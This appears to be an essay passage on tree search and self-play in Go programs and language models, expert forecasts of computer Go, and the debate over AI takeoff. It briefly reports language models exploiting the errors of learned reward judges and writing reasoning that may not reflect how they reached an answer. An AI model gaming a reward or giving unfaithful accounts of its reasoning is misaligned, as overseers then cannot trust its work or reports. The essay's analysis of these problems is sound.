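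One difficulty involved the number of possible continuations. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. With 50,000 choices, an answer of 10,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, compared with 10³⁶⁰ typical-length games of Go. As in Go, the size alone explains little, because nearly all of these texts are gibberish to which the model gives almost no probability. The difficulty came from the limit DeepSeek set on how many continuations the search could add at each point. This kept the tree manageable, but the search could then get stuck with mediocre continuations.

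Suppose the search samples eight continuations, and each has a 2% chance of containing the idea that would solve the problem. The chance that at least one contains it is only 15%. If none does, further visits can't help, because the idea is not in the tree. A Go program, however, can list every legal move, and the bonus for a neglected move keeps growing until the search tries it.

The other reason was that DeepSeek found it hard to train the value model, which has to estimate from an unfinished answer whether the finished answer will be correct. A Go position contains nearly everything that matters for the rest of the game, and self-play provides millions of positions with exact results. An unfinished solution is harder to judge, because one wrong sign can spoil an argument that looks convincing, while a clumsy approach may still work. When the value estimates are poor, the search seldom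 finds better answers than the language model would write without it, so the model can't learn from the search as AlphaGo Zero's network did.

DeepSeek also dropped process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning instead of the final answer. In general reasoning, it is hard to define where a step begins and ends, and hard to check automatically whether it is correct. Using a learned model to judge the steps also makes reward hacking more likely, and the judge needs retraining as the language model changes.

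### Where tree search and step-by-step scoring helped

Although one team failed with these methods early on, others have made them work by avoiding one or more of the same difficulties.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers trained a scorer on human labels for about 800,000 individual steps in solutions to maths problems. When the scorer chose among many finished solutions to each test problem, it picked a correct one for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a scorer trained only on final answers. The scorer was not used to train the model that wrote the solutions, so that model could not learn to write for a high score.

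Microsoft's rStar-Math (2025) used MCTS and partly checked intermediate steps by running code. The model wrote each step in words and as a short piece of Python, and the search discarded steps whose code failed to run. After four rounds of search and retraining, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 90% of a standard set of maths problems, up from 59%.

*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) puts MCTS into the reinforcement learning loop. Each branch of its tree is a step of reasoning instead of a single token, which makes the tree far smaller. A verifier takes the place of a learned value model, scoring each final answer +1 if it is correct and −1 otherwise. The search passes that score back along the branch, giving later steps more of the credit or blame. In a ten-step solution, the tenth step gets the full score and the second step gets a fifth of it.

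Two other changes adapt the search to text. DeepSearch compares all the unfinished branches of the tree at once and extends the most promising, instead of working down from the root on each visit. If every finished answer is wrong, the model trains on the one it was most confident about, which worked better than choosing one at random.

A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 62.95% on a group of maths tests, a record for its size at the time. A rival approach that trained for longer used 5.7 times as much computing time. Even so, Wu and colleagues found it infeasible to run tree search on every problem, so they used it only on those the model usually failed. Their result fits what Hamrick and colleagues found, that search often helps more in training than in play. But the model was small and a program could check the answers to the problems, so the result is weak evidence about whether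 tree search would be worth the extra computation in the largest models.

### Search inside a single text

DeepSeek-R1-Zero nevertheless learned to do something that looks like search. During training, its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it more often checked its work or dropped one approach for another. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning. DeepSeek did not teach it any of this and only rewarded correct answers.

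The puzzle of making 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each exactly once, shows how this can work. A model might write 8 × 3 = 24, then write that the remaining 3 and 8 spoil the total, and go back. It might then write that whole numbers seem to lead nowhere and try a fraction. 8 ÷ 3 is two and two thirds, 3 minus that is one third, and 8 divided by one third is 24. The text contains candidate moves, a judgement of each and a return to an earlier point, which are the main parts of a tree search. The model can do this while predicting one token at a time because each prediction takes everything written so far as input.

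Written search has the advantage over MCTS that a text can record why an attempt failed, while a Go program's tree stores only counts and averages. One remark about fractions can rule out dozens of branches at once. However, nothing forces the model to revisit a neglected idea, and it has to work out the consequences of each step itself, which exact code did in AlphaGo.

The model can also attempt a problem several times independently. Taking a majority vote over 16 answers to each AIME problem raised R1-Zero's accuracy from 77.9% to 86.7%. This is a very simple form of search in which the attempts share no information.

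Some evidence suggests that the written reasoning is not always what produces the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study of open models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had minimal effect on the answer, and removing half the steps barely reduced accuracy. This is a good reason not to treat the reasoning as a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the reasoning works as a form of search, because one could also delete most of the branches in a Go program's search tree without changing the move it plays.

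*The Illusion of Thinking* (Farajtabar, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty could be raised gradually. The models failed to follow explicit algorithms consistently, and beyond a certain difficulty their accuracy collapsed completely. Beyond that point they also wrote less, although they had room to continue. MCTS never stops early in this way, since it runs until it reaches a fixed number of visits or a time limit. These results are from mid-2025 and may not hold for models released since.

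### Self-play without a game

Self-play kept Go programs supplied with opponents of their own strength. A language model learning from checkable answers similarly needs problems matched to its ability, because it learns nothing from problems it always or never solves. A fixed set of problems becomes too easy as the model improves.

In Absolute Zero, a 2025 method from Tsinghua University and partners, one model both invents programming puzzles and solves them. For example, it might write a short program and an input, then have to predict the output. Running the program gives the correct answer, so no human has to supply one. The model's reward for inventing a puzzle is 1 minus the share of its attempts to solve it that succeed, or 0 if none do. A puzzle it solves one time in four therefore gets 0.75, while one it always solves gets 0. This encourages the model to invent puzzles that are hard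 but possible. The model improved at mathematics as well as programming, although it had already learned from human text before the self-play began.

R-Zero, also from 2025, has no exact check on answers. One copy of a model writes maths questions and another answers each one several times, with the most common answer treated as correct. As the questions became harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%. In Go, the rules determine the winner correctly even as a program's opponent gets stronger.

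Language models can also be trained by playing actual games. In SPIRAL (2025), a model played tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game and a negotiation game against itself. Training on the poker game alone raised a small model's scores on maths tests by more than 8%. The model may have learned general habits such as going through cases one by one. Because the maths tests are quite different from the game, it is hard to say which part of the training caused the gain.

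### Life and death as a test of search

Go problems can test how well a language model searches. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 600 life-and-death problems, 200 at each of three difficulty levels. The main line averages about three moves in the easy problems and about twelve in the hard ones. In one version of the test, the model chose its first move from four options, and the three wrong options were plausible moves near the right one. In the other version, it could play anywhere.

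| First move correct (%) | Easy: four options | Easy: free | Medium: four options | Medium: free | Hard: four options | Hard: free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80 | 65 | 40 | 21 | 33 | 19 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 34 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 17 | 26 | 8 | 34 | 5 |
| MCTS without a network | 33 | 5 | 32 | 1 | 22 | 1 |
| KataGo | 97 | 49 | 75 | 46 | 58 | 43 |

MCTS had 200 playouts per problem and KataGo had 200 visits. Bai and colleagues point to Gemini's fall from 80% on easy problems with four options to 19% on hard problems with a free choice. Nearly all of that fall comes from the harder problems. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model that solves a share k of the problems and guesses the rest will score k + (1 − k)/4. By that formula, Gemini solved about 73% of the easy problems, 20% of the medium ones and 11% of the hard ones without guessing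 when it had four options. With a free choice it scored 65%, 21% and 19%. Kimi-K2.5 did depend on the options at the easy level, where it scored 36% with them after the same correction and 28% without them.

With a free choice of moves, KataGo surprisingly did worse than Gemini on the easy problems, probably because each problem fills only a small part of the board. KataGo is designed to win the whole game, and a move elsewhere may have been worth more than saving or killing one group. Its scores with four options are a fairer measure of what a guided search can do.

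Bai and colleagues also scored the reasoning itself. A language model converted each text into a tree of the moves considered, and the search score combined three measurements:

score = 100 × [0.5 × (1 − W) + 0.3 × F + 0.2 × (1 − R)]

W is the share of the tree spent on wrong first moves. F is 1 if the model examined the correct move first and 0 if it did not. R measures how late the correct move appeared, from 0 if it came first to 1 if it never appeared.

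Suppose a model considers three first moves, examines the correct one second, and spends 8 of its 20 steps on it. W is 0.6, F is 0 and R is one third, for a score of 33. If it had started with the correct move and divided its steps in the same way, it would have scored 70. Half of the score therefore depends on where the model looks first. In AlphaGo, the policy network determined this, not the search. A player who examines a tempting wrong move, refutes it and then finds the right one has searched well but gets a low score.

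Across models, the score correlates closely with accuracy (0.91), but some correlation is inevitable because a model that never considers the right move can't choose it. The Gemini texts are only summaries of the models' reasoning.

The wrong answers had several causes besides poor search. Models misread coordinates, lost track of which stones were on the board or did not consider the opponent's best reply. In a smaller test with ten problems per model, Bai and colleagues rotated the board 180 degrees, which does not change the problem, and the models gave the equivalent answer only 60% of the time. A Go program that miscounted liberties would also play badly, however good its search was. TsuGO shows that these models could not reliably carry out a precise search on their own, but it doesn't isolate the reason. The test did not include the stronger models that Google and the other companies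 have since released.

### What LoGos learned, and from whom

General reasoning skill helped little with Go. DeepSeek-R1, which did well in mathematics, proposed a reasonable move in only 17.6% of 1,000 test positions from ordinary games. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) set out to close this gap with LoGos, a language model that explains its moves in words.

For each of 10 million positions from human games, KataGo listed its best moves, with likely continuations and winning chances. A program turned these lists into sentences that go through a few candidate moves and then pick one. LoGos trained on this text, along with Go commentaries and examples of reasoning in mathematics and programming. It then went through reinforcement learning, using the method DeepSeek used of comparing groups of answers, with rewards based on KataGo's judgements.

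LoGos earned a reward of up to 1 for picking KataGo's first choice, up to 0.8 for its second or third, and up to 0.6 for the rest of the top ten, with deductions for choosing a worse move and for misjudging the chance of winning. Suppose LoGos picks KataGo's second choice, which wins 50% of the time when the best move wins 54%, and estimates its chance of winning at 55%. Its reward is 0.8 minus 0.06 for the weaker move and 0.03 for the wrong estimate, which leaves 0.71.

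The smaller version of LoGos then proposed a reasonable move in 88.1% of the test positions, compared with 34.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model in the comparison. Ma and colleagues rate this version of LoGos as comparable to human professionals. However, the test is lenient. Any move on KataGo's list counts as correct, and even a network that imitates 18-kyu beginners scores 67.4%.

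Nearly everything LoGos learned about good moves came from KataGo, which had learned it through self-play and tree search. Stockfish's evaluation network learned from Leela in a similar way. LoGos therefore shows that a language model can learn the results of a search and put them into words, but it did not find those results by writing out its own reasoning.

Bai and colleagues also tried LoGos on their life-and-death problems, where it often played in another part of the board. They concluded that it had learned to imitate whole-game play instead of pursuing a local goal. But KataGo, which LoGos learned from, may well have played elsewhere too when it was free to play anywhere, so LoGos could have been reproducing KataGo's choices. The format may also have been a problem, because LoGos learned from lists of moves in the order of play, and a composed problem has no such list.

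### The dispute over whether language models search

In the autumn of 2026 Thore Graepel, a core member of the AlphaGo team, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that language models do not reason. ASCII.jp's *直感頼みのLLMに 「第37手」は打てるか？*, a Japanese summary under his name, begins with AlphaGo's move 37, which came from a search that compared possible futures, though people describe it as machine intuition. The policy network alone would almost certainly have rejected the move. Graepel thinks a language model has only the intuitive half of such a system, and that a long chain of written reasoning is more of the same prediction, with no separate mechanism to test it.

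机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) sets out the three shortcomings he lists:

- The model keeps no explicit record of which hypotheses it is considering, how confident it is in each and what remains open.
- Its knowledge and its way of using that knowledge are tangled together in the same network.
- The reasoning it writes down may be a story made up afterwards.

AlphaGo did keep such a record in its search tree, and Graepel wants a general system to do the same. A separate judge would accept a new claim only if the evidence supported it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, agreed that real reasoning has to involve search. Graepel has a commercial interest in the argument. He left Google DeepMind in the summer of 2026, and *Metis Reasoning* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has co-founded a London company of the same name to build this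 kind of system.

David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto objected that all three shortcomings apply to people too. Graepel answered that people reason badly on their own, much better with pen and paper, and really well only when they follow the scientific method. Duvenaud replied that in that case giving language models similar tools should be enough. Both accept that a predictor can be part of a system that reasons, so the remaining disagreement is about how much structure has to come from outside the model.

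The history of Go partly supports Graepel on move 37. The search chose the move because the value network rated the resulting positions highly, but that rating was also a learned intuition. KataGo's losses to the ring attack show that searching an explicit tree did not protect a program when its intuition was wrong.

The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to reconcile with the claim that these systems can't reason. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how well computers can approximate the best solution to a task, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. In Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, is quoted as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction. In December Anthropic published a short paper, signed by its model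 Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. According to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (December 2026), an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. Such results resemble move 37 in that experts had not thought of them but could then verify that they worked.

A finished proof doesn't show whether the models searched in Graepel's sense. It could have come from one long text, thousands of separate attempts, or a program that kept track of partial results. AlphaProof, which uses explicit tree search, is an example of the last kind and has also solved hard problems. The distinction matters less in mathematics, because a proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct however the model found it.

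The distinction matters more where no such check exists. When critics pressed him, Graepel asked whether language models are reliable in fields where nobody can verify the answer, and whether people would let one decide their medical treatment. One critic conceded that people would not do so yet, but blamed current training methods rather than the models' design. Graepel's own proposal faces the same problem, because he suggests that language models could help assess whether the evidence supports a claim. A system trained against such a judge could learn to exploit its errors, as DeepSeek's models did with their reward models.

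## Forecasts about Go compared with what happened

The record of expert forecasts about when a computer would win at Go consists of a handful of dated predictions, and most of them were shorter than later accounts suggest. Writers on AI often claim that experts were wrong by many years. CNA, an American research organisation, states that before 2016 most AI experts expected a computer victory to take another 15 to 20 years. Nobody seems to have surveyed experts on the question, so it is hard to know where such figures come from.

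### What people predicted

The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) appeared a few months after Deep Blue's victory at chess. Its longest forecast came from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist in Princeton and a Go fan, who thought a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. He based this on the weakness of existing programs, all of which a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat within months. David Fotland, who wrote the program Many Faces of Go, told the newspaper that brute-force search was "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and that a program had to play smart like a person.

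According to the same article, a Go computer as fast as Deep Blue would have needed a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead. Cutting that to three minutes would take about 18 doublings of speed, or 36 years at one doubling every two years. A forecast of a century therefore makes sense only if programmers would be extremely slow to teach computers to judge a position.

Even in 1997, the Ing prize results supported a better forecast than Hut's, which was at least eighty years too late. Handtalk won that year with an 11-stone handicap, and the winning handicap had been falling by about a stone a year. If the best professionals were three stones stronger than the youngsters Handtalk played, programs improving at that rate would have caught up with them around 2011, five years earlier than they did.

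Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, predicted in 2007 that a machine could reach world-champion level within ten years. His date was right, but he wrongly expected the machine to use an exhaustive search like Deep Blue's and doubted that Monte Carlo techniques would matter much. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated the existing trend and estimated that reaching that level would take four more years.

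In a *Wired* article that the American Go E-Journal reported on in May 2014, Alan Levinovitz asked Rémi Coulom when a program would win without a handicap. Coulom, whose program Crazy Stone still needed a four-stone handicap against a top professional, said maybe ten years, but added that he did not like to make predictions. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published the same year, also gives about a decade, assuming that programs would keep gaining one dan a year. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) gave no date in its headline but suggested that programs might finally master the game through randomness. AlphaGo used random playouts, though AlphaGo Zero dropped them. Early in 2015, Michael Bowling, whose group had just essentially solved a form of two-player poker, estimated that it would take five years at most.

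| Year | Forecaster | Expected wait | Actual wait, to March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Hut | 100 years or more | 19 years |
| 2007 | Hsu | up to 10 years | about 8 years |
| 2011 | Yamashita | 4 years | about 5 years |
| 2014 | Coulom | maybe 10 years | 2 years |
| 2014 | Bostrom | about 10 years | 2 years |
| 2015 | Bowling | at most 5 years | 1 year |

Coulom knew Go programs as well as anyone, but his forecast was far off. He made it when progress against professionals had stalled, and the first deep networks that predicted expert moves well appeared only at the end of that year.

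Opinion shifted quickly after DeepMind announced in January 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui. Just before the match with Lee Sedol, the crowd forecasts on two public sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, were both about 65% for an AlphaGo win.

### Whether AlphaGo was a jump

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a technological jump by the number of years that progress at the earlier rate would have taken to produce the same improvement. For Go, the earlier rate is fairly well documented. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) combined prize matches, server ratings and programmers' estimates, and found a gain of about one stone a year over three decades. She published two years before AlphaGo played Fan Hui, so she can't have chosen the measure to make AlphaGo look ordinary.

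In DeepMind's ratings, Crazy Stone had 1929 Elo points and the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol had 3739. AlphaGo won 4–1, which would put Lee near 3500, though five games are too few for a reliable rating. DeepMind counted 230 points as one stone, so Crazy Stone was about seven stones weaker than Lee. If programs had improved by one stone a year, one would have caught up with him around 2022, about six years later than AlphaGo did.

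Whether AlphaGo was a big jump in progress depends on which years the trend line covers. After programs adopted Monte Carlo tree search, they climbed eight ranks between 2006 and 2011, or about 1.6 a year. A line through those years reaches Lee's level at about the time AlphaGo did, which may be why Yamashita's forecast was so close. A line through 2012 to 2014, when progress had slowed, reaches that level far later.

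DeepMind's programs also kept improving after the match in Seoul. In a written debate in 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated how far ahead of the earlier trend they were. He took the earlier rate of progress as 200 Elo points a year and placed AlphaZero about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At that rate the gain would have taken sixteen years, but it took five, which put AlphaZero eleven years ahead. Some of the gain came from using more hardware during play, and self-play ratings exaggerate gains at the top. Christiano began the debate thinking DeepMind had been five or six years ahead and ended with a best guess of ten.

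*AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page of notes on this debate, raises the question of whether DeepMind itself saw a sudden jump. AlphaGo's four published ratings look more like a steep rise: 3144 in October 2015, 3739 in March 2016, 4858 in January 2017 and 5185 in October 2017. The average gain was about 1,000 points a year, five times the old rate. Four ratings can't rule out a jump between versions or before the Fan Hui match.

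Measured by handicap, programs gained about six stones on top professionals between 2014 and 2026, which is half the rate that Grace found. But if KataGo is within a stone of perfect play, as Morse believes, programs had little room left to improve, and handicaps could not have shown a faster rise for long.

Programs had overtaken most Go players well before people outside the game noticed, which made the victory seem more sudden to outsiders. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs took at least 30 years to get from beginner level, which they had passed by 1987, to superhuman level in 2017. By 2011, Zen was in the top 5% of ranked players on its server.

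AlphaGo's advance, equal to six to ten years of progress at the previous rate, was probably bigger than any in computer chess but very small next to that of the first transatlantic telegraph cable. AI Impacts (2015) examined 38 measures of technological progress and found ten events that each clearly amounted to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Nuclear weapons advanced the energy per weight of explosives by about 7,000 years, and the telegraph cable advanced the speed of messages by about 2,000. The cases include chess but not Go. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no advance of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018, and the most notable was equal to four.

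### Hardware, money and ideas

Grace estimated that faster hardware accounted for roughly half of the progress in Go until 2013. Doubling the computing power added about 100 Elo points, and each further doubling added less.

AlphaGo's results suggest that hardware mattered at least as much to its lead as its networks and search did. With one GPU and two seconds a move, it was only about one stone stronger than Crazy Stone. Running the same networks and search on the largest cluster added nearly 1,000 rating points, or more than four stones. Miles Brundage, who studies AI policy, objected in early 2016 that comparing AlphaGo on a cluster with Crazy Stone on far less hardware confuses the best play possible on a small computer with the best possible on an enormous one.

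Nobody ran Crazy Stone or Zen on a similar cluster, so there is no comparison on similar hardware. A cluster that size probably would not have made them competitive, because the gains from added hardware shrank quickly for programs that relied on playouts. The networks made that much hardware useful.

The effect of money is harder to separate from that of hardware, because money buys hardware. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) cites an OpenAI estimate that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012. At one doubling every two years, chips would have become only about six times faster in that period. Most of the growth came from running many more chips for longer, and from using chips better suited to neural networks. Money also paid for staff. Individuals, pairs and university groups had written nearly all the earlier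 Go programs, whereas 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo.

Other teams were also using DeepMind's main idea, adding deep networks to tree search. In the months before DeepMind announced its result, Facebook's program gained two or three dan, and an experimental version of Zen with networks briefly reached 7 dan. In 2019 KataGo, using fewer than 30 GPUs, surpassed a replica of AlphaZero. It had DeepMind's papers to build on, so its success doesn't show when a small team would have reached that level without them. Still, a champion-level program would probably have appeared around 2020 even if Google had never taken an interest, which is close to what Grace's trend implies.

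### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* uses Go as one of its main examples, along with chess, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that can use more and more computation, most importantly search and learning, have ended up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge. He says that building in knowledge helps in the short run and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who relied on general methods instead. He thinks this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers tend to plan as if they will always have about as much as they have now.

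Much of Go's history fits Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson." Hand-written programs gained little from faster machines, while programs that used Monte Carlo tree search improved with every doubling in speed. Each version from AlphaGo to AlphaZero used less human knowledge than the one before and played better. In 1997, Fotland advised making the program play smart like a person, which is almost exactly the attitude Sutton warns against.

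The lesson is much less useful for choosing a method in advance. Hsu also expected search and faster machines to succeed, but he chose the wrong kind of search. Brügmann's Gobble could run 10,000 playouts from a position in 1993. Some fifteen years later, MoGo needed only 3,000 per move to win most of its small-board games against GNU Go. MoGo's playouts were better, and Gobble may have taken far longer over each move, but computing power was clearly not the only thing missing in 1993. Researchers still had to invent a way to grow a tree from the playouts, a rule for dividing the visits, and RAVE.

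Convolution is hard to classify as either a general method or built-in knowledge. It assumes that the same small shapes matter wherever they occur, which is knowledge about Go but is also true of photographs. Sutton allows for this, and mentions convolution as one of the few assumptions that modern vision systems keep. But if an assumption that suits both boards and photographs counts as general, the distinction is rather unclear, and it gives little help to a researcher deciding what to build in.

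KataGo's Go-specific techniques cut the training computation it needed by a factor of about 2.6. If computing power doubles every two years, faster computers would provide the same gain in a little under three years, so the advantage is real but short-lived, as Sutton would predict. However, KataGo's whole fiftyfold saving over ELF OpenGo is equivalent to about eleven years of faster computers, and much of it came from better general design. Sutton's essay is a case against building in knowledge of a specific problem, and people who quote it as a case for simply buying more computers are misreading it.

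The ring attack fits the forecasts worst. Years of self-play had not taught KataGo to protect its rings of stones. Its developers stopped the known attack by training it on a small number of positions they had picked themselves. New versions of the attack got past this patch, but the patch still helped more than using more computation in the usual way had.

Sutton also doesn't say how long to expect to wait. For nearly forty years after Zobrist's program, anyone who wanted a better Go program within a year was right to write more rules.

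### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson debated "foom", the idea that one AI project could improve so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought this could happen, while Hanson expected an economy of many firms, each supplying parts and knowledge that the others needed.

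AlphaGo Zero restarted the argument in October 2017. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took it as evidence for his side. He argued that centuries of accumulated Go knowledge should have protected the field from rapid gains, yet the program had discarded all of it and become stronger. A single laboratory had built it with a fairly simple design and no network of specialist suppliers. He also pointed out that in two years Go had gone from having no program close to a professional to having programs far beyond any human, without any AI improving itself. He granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but replied that people had still needed centuries to learn it. He admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's gains, and concluded that reality had turned out more extreme than his own position.

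In what may be his best argument, quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, Yudkowsky argues that nearly everything in AlphaGo already existed, yet it broke the trend in Go. Steady progress in a technology's components therefore doesn't guarantee steady progress in what it can do.

Hanson answered that the dispute had always been about whether one small system could outgrow everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy, not about single tasks. Computer science had already produced simple, general tools with superhuman results, such as sorting methods and linear regression. He considered AlphaGo Zero a fine addition to them and had never claimed that there were none left to find. But people solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and the main difficulty there is managing the complexity, so no single design idea decides the outcome.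 One more tool is therefore hardly evidence about the dispute either way. He thought that progress averaged over all fields had been slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries.

Their underlying disagreement was about whether a broad system has to be complicated. A reader who leaned towards Hanson's view proposed a sensible test, which was to check whether long-run data show AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex.

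Language models have since come close to passing it. One basic type of network, trained to predict text and then to earn rewards, can translate, write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Hanson's forecast of centuries now looks far too long. He was right to stress accumulated knowledge, though, because these models learned from what people had written, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples. Yudkowsky had foreseen that his opponents might fall back on arguing that an AI could not absorb such knowledge quickly, which turned out to be wrong.

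So far, events have fit Hanson's view of foom better than Yudkowsky's. Several companies in the United States and China have strong models, none is far ahead of the others, and all depend on a long chain of suppliers for chips and power. But Yudkowsky's main argument was about AI that improves AI, and AlphaGo Zero was not direct evidence for or against it.

### How much one game can prove

People picked Go as a test because computers were bad at it. In 1997 The New York Times wrote that a computer's victory over a human champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as real intelligence. A program won such a victory in 2016, but it could only play Go. A task's difficulty for the methods of one period turned out to be a poor guide to how much general intelligence the task requires.

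Grace warns about a related bias. Performance tends to improve faster on problems with a clear score, because researchers can aim at the score, and a problem singled out after it has improved will exaggerate the usual rate of progress. Both concerns apply to Go, which has an unambiguous score and was cited as an example of sudden progress only after AlphaGo won. People also remember the forecasts selectively, still repeating Hut's estimate of a hundred years when hardly anyone remembers Yamashita's estimate of four.

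Relying on memory makes it harder to compare the forecasts with what happened. In the 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky recalled that expert forecasters had given AlphaGo only a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol. When a reader pointed out that public forecasting sites had put the chance at about 65%, he replied that he had meant a more select group. According to one reader's summary, Christiano objected that nothing in his view of gradual progress made AlphaGo particularly surprising, so Yudkowsky should either stop counting it as a success for his own view or offer bets on similar future events.

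One game is enough to refute a universal claim, such as the claim that a machine can't surpass centuries of human expertise without studying it, but it is very weak evidence of how often such things happen. AI Impacts makes this point about AlphaZero, though it had not investigated the supposed jump. It argues that a single jump among the many areas where AI was advancing would barely raise the odds of another in any particular area. The jump would be stronger evidence if people had already been working hard on the same measure. AlphaZero's lead was supposed to be greatest in playing several games with one program, but AI Impacts did not know whether anyone had been working hard on that.
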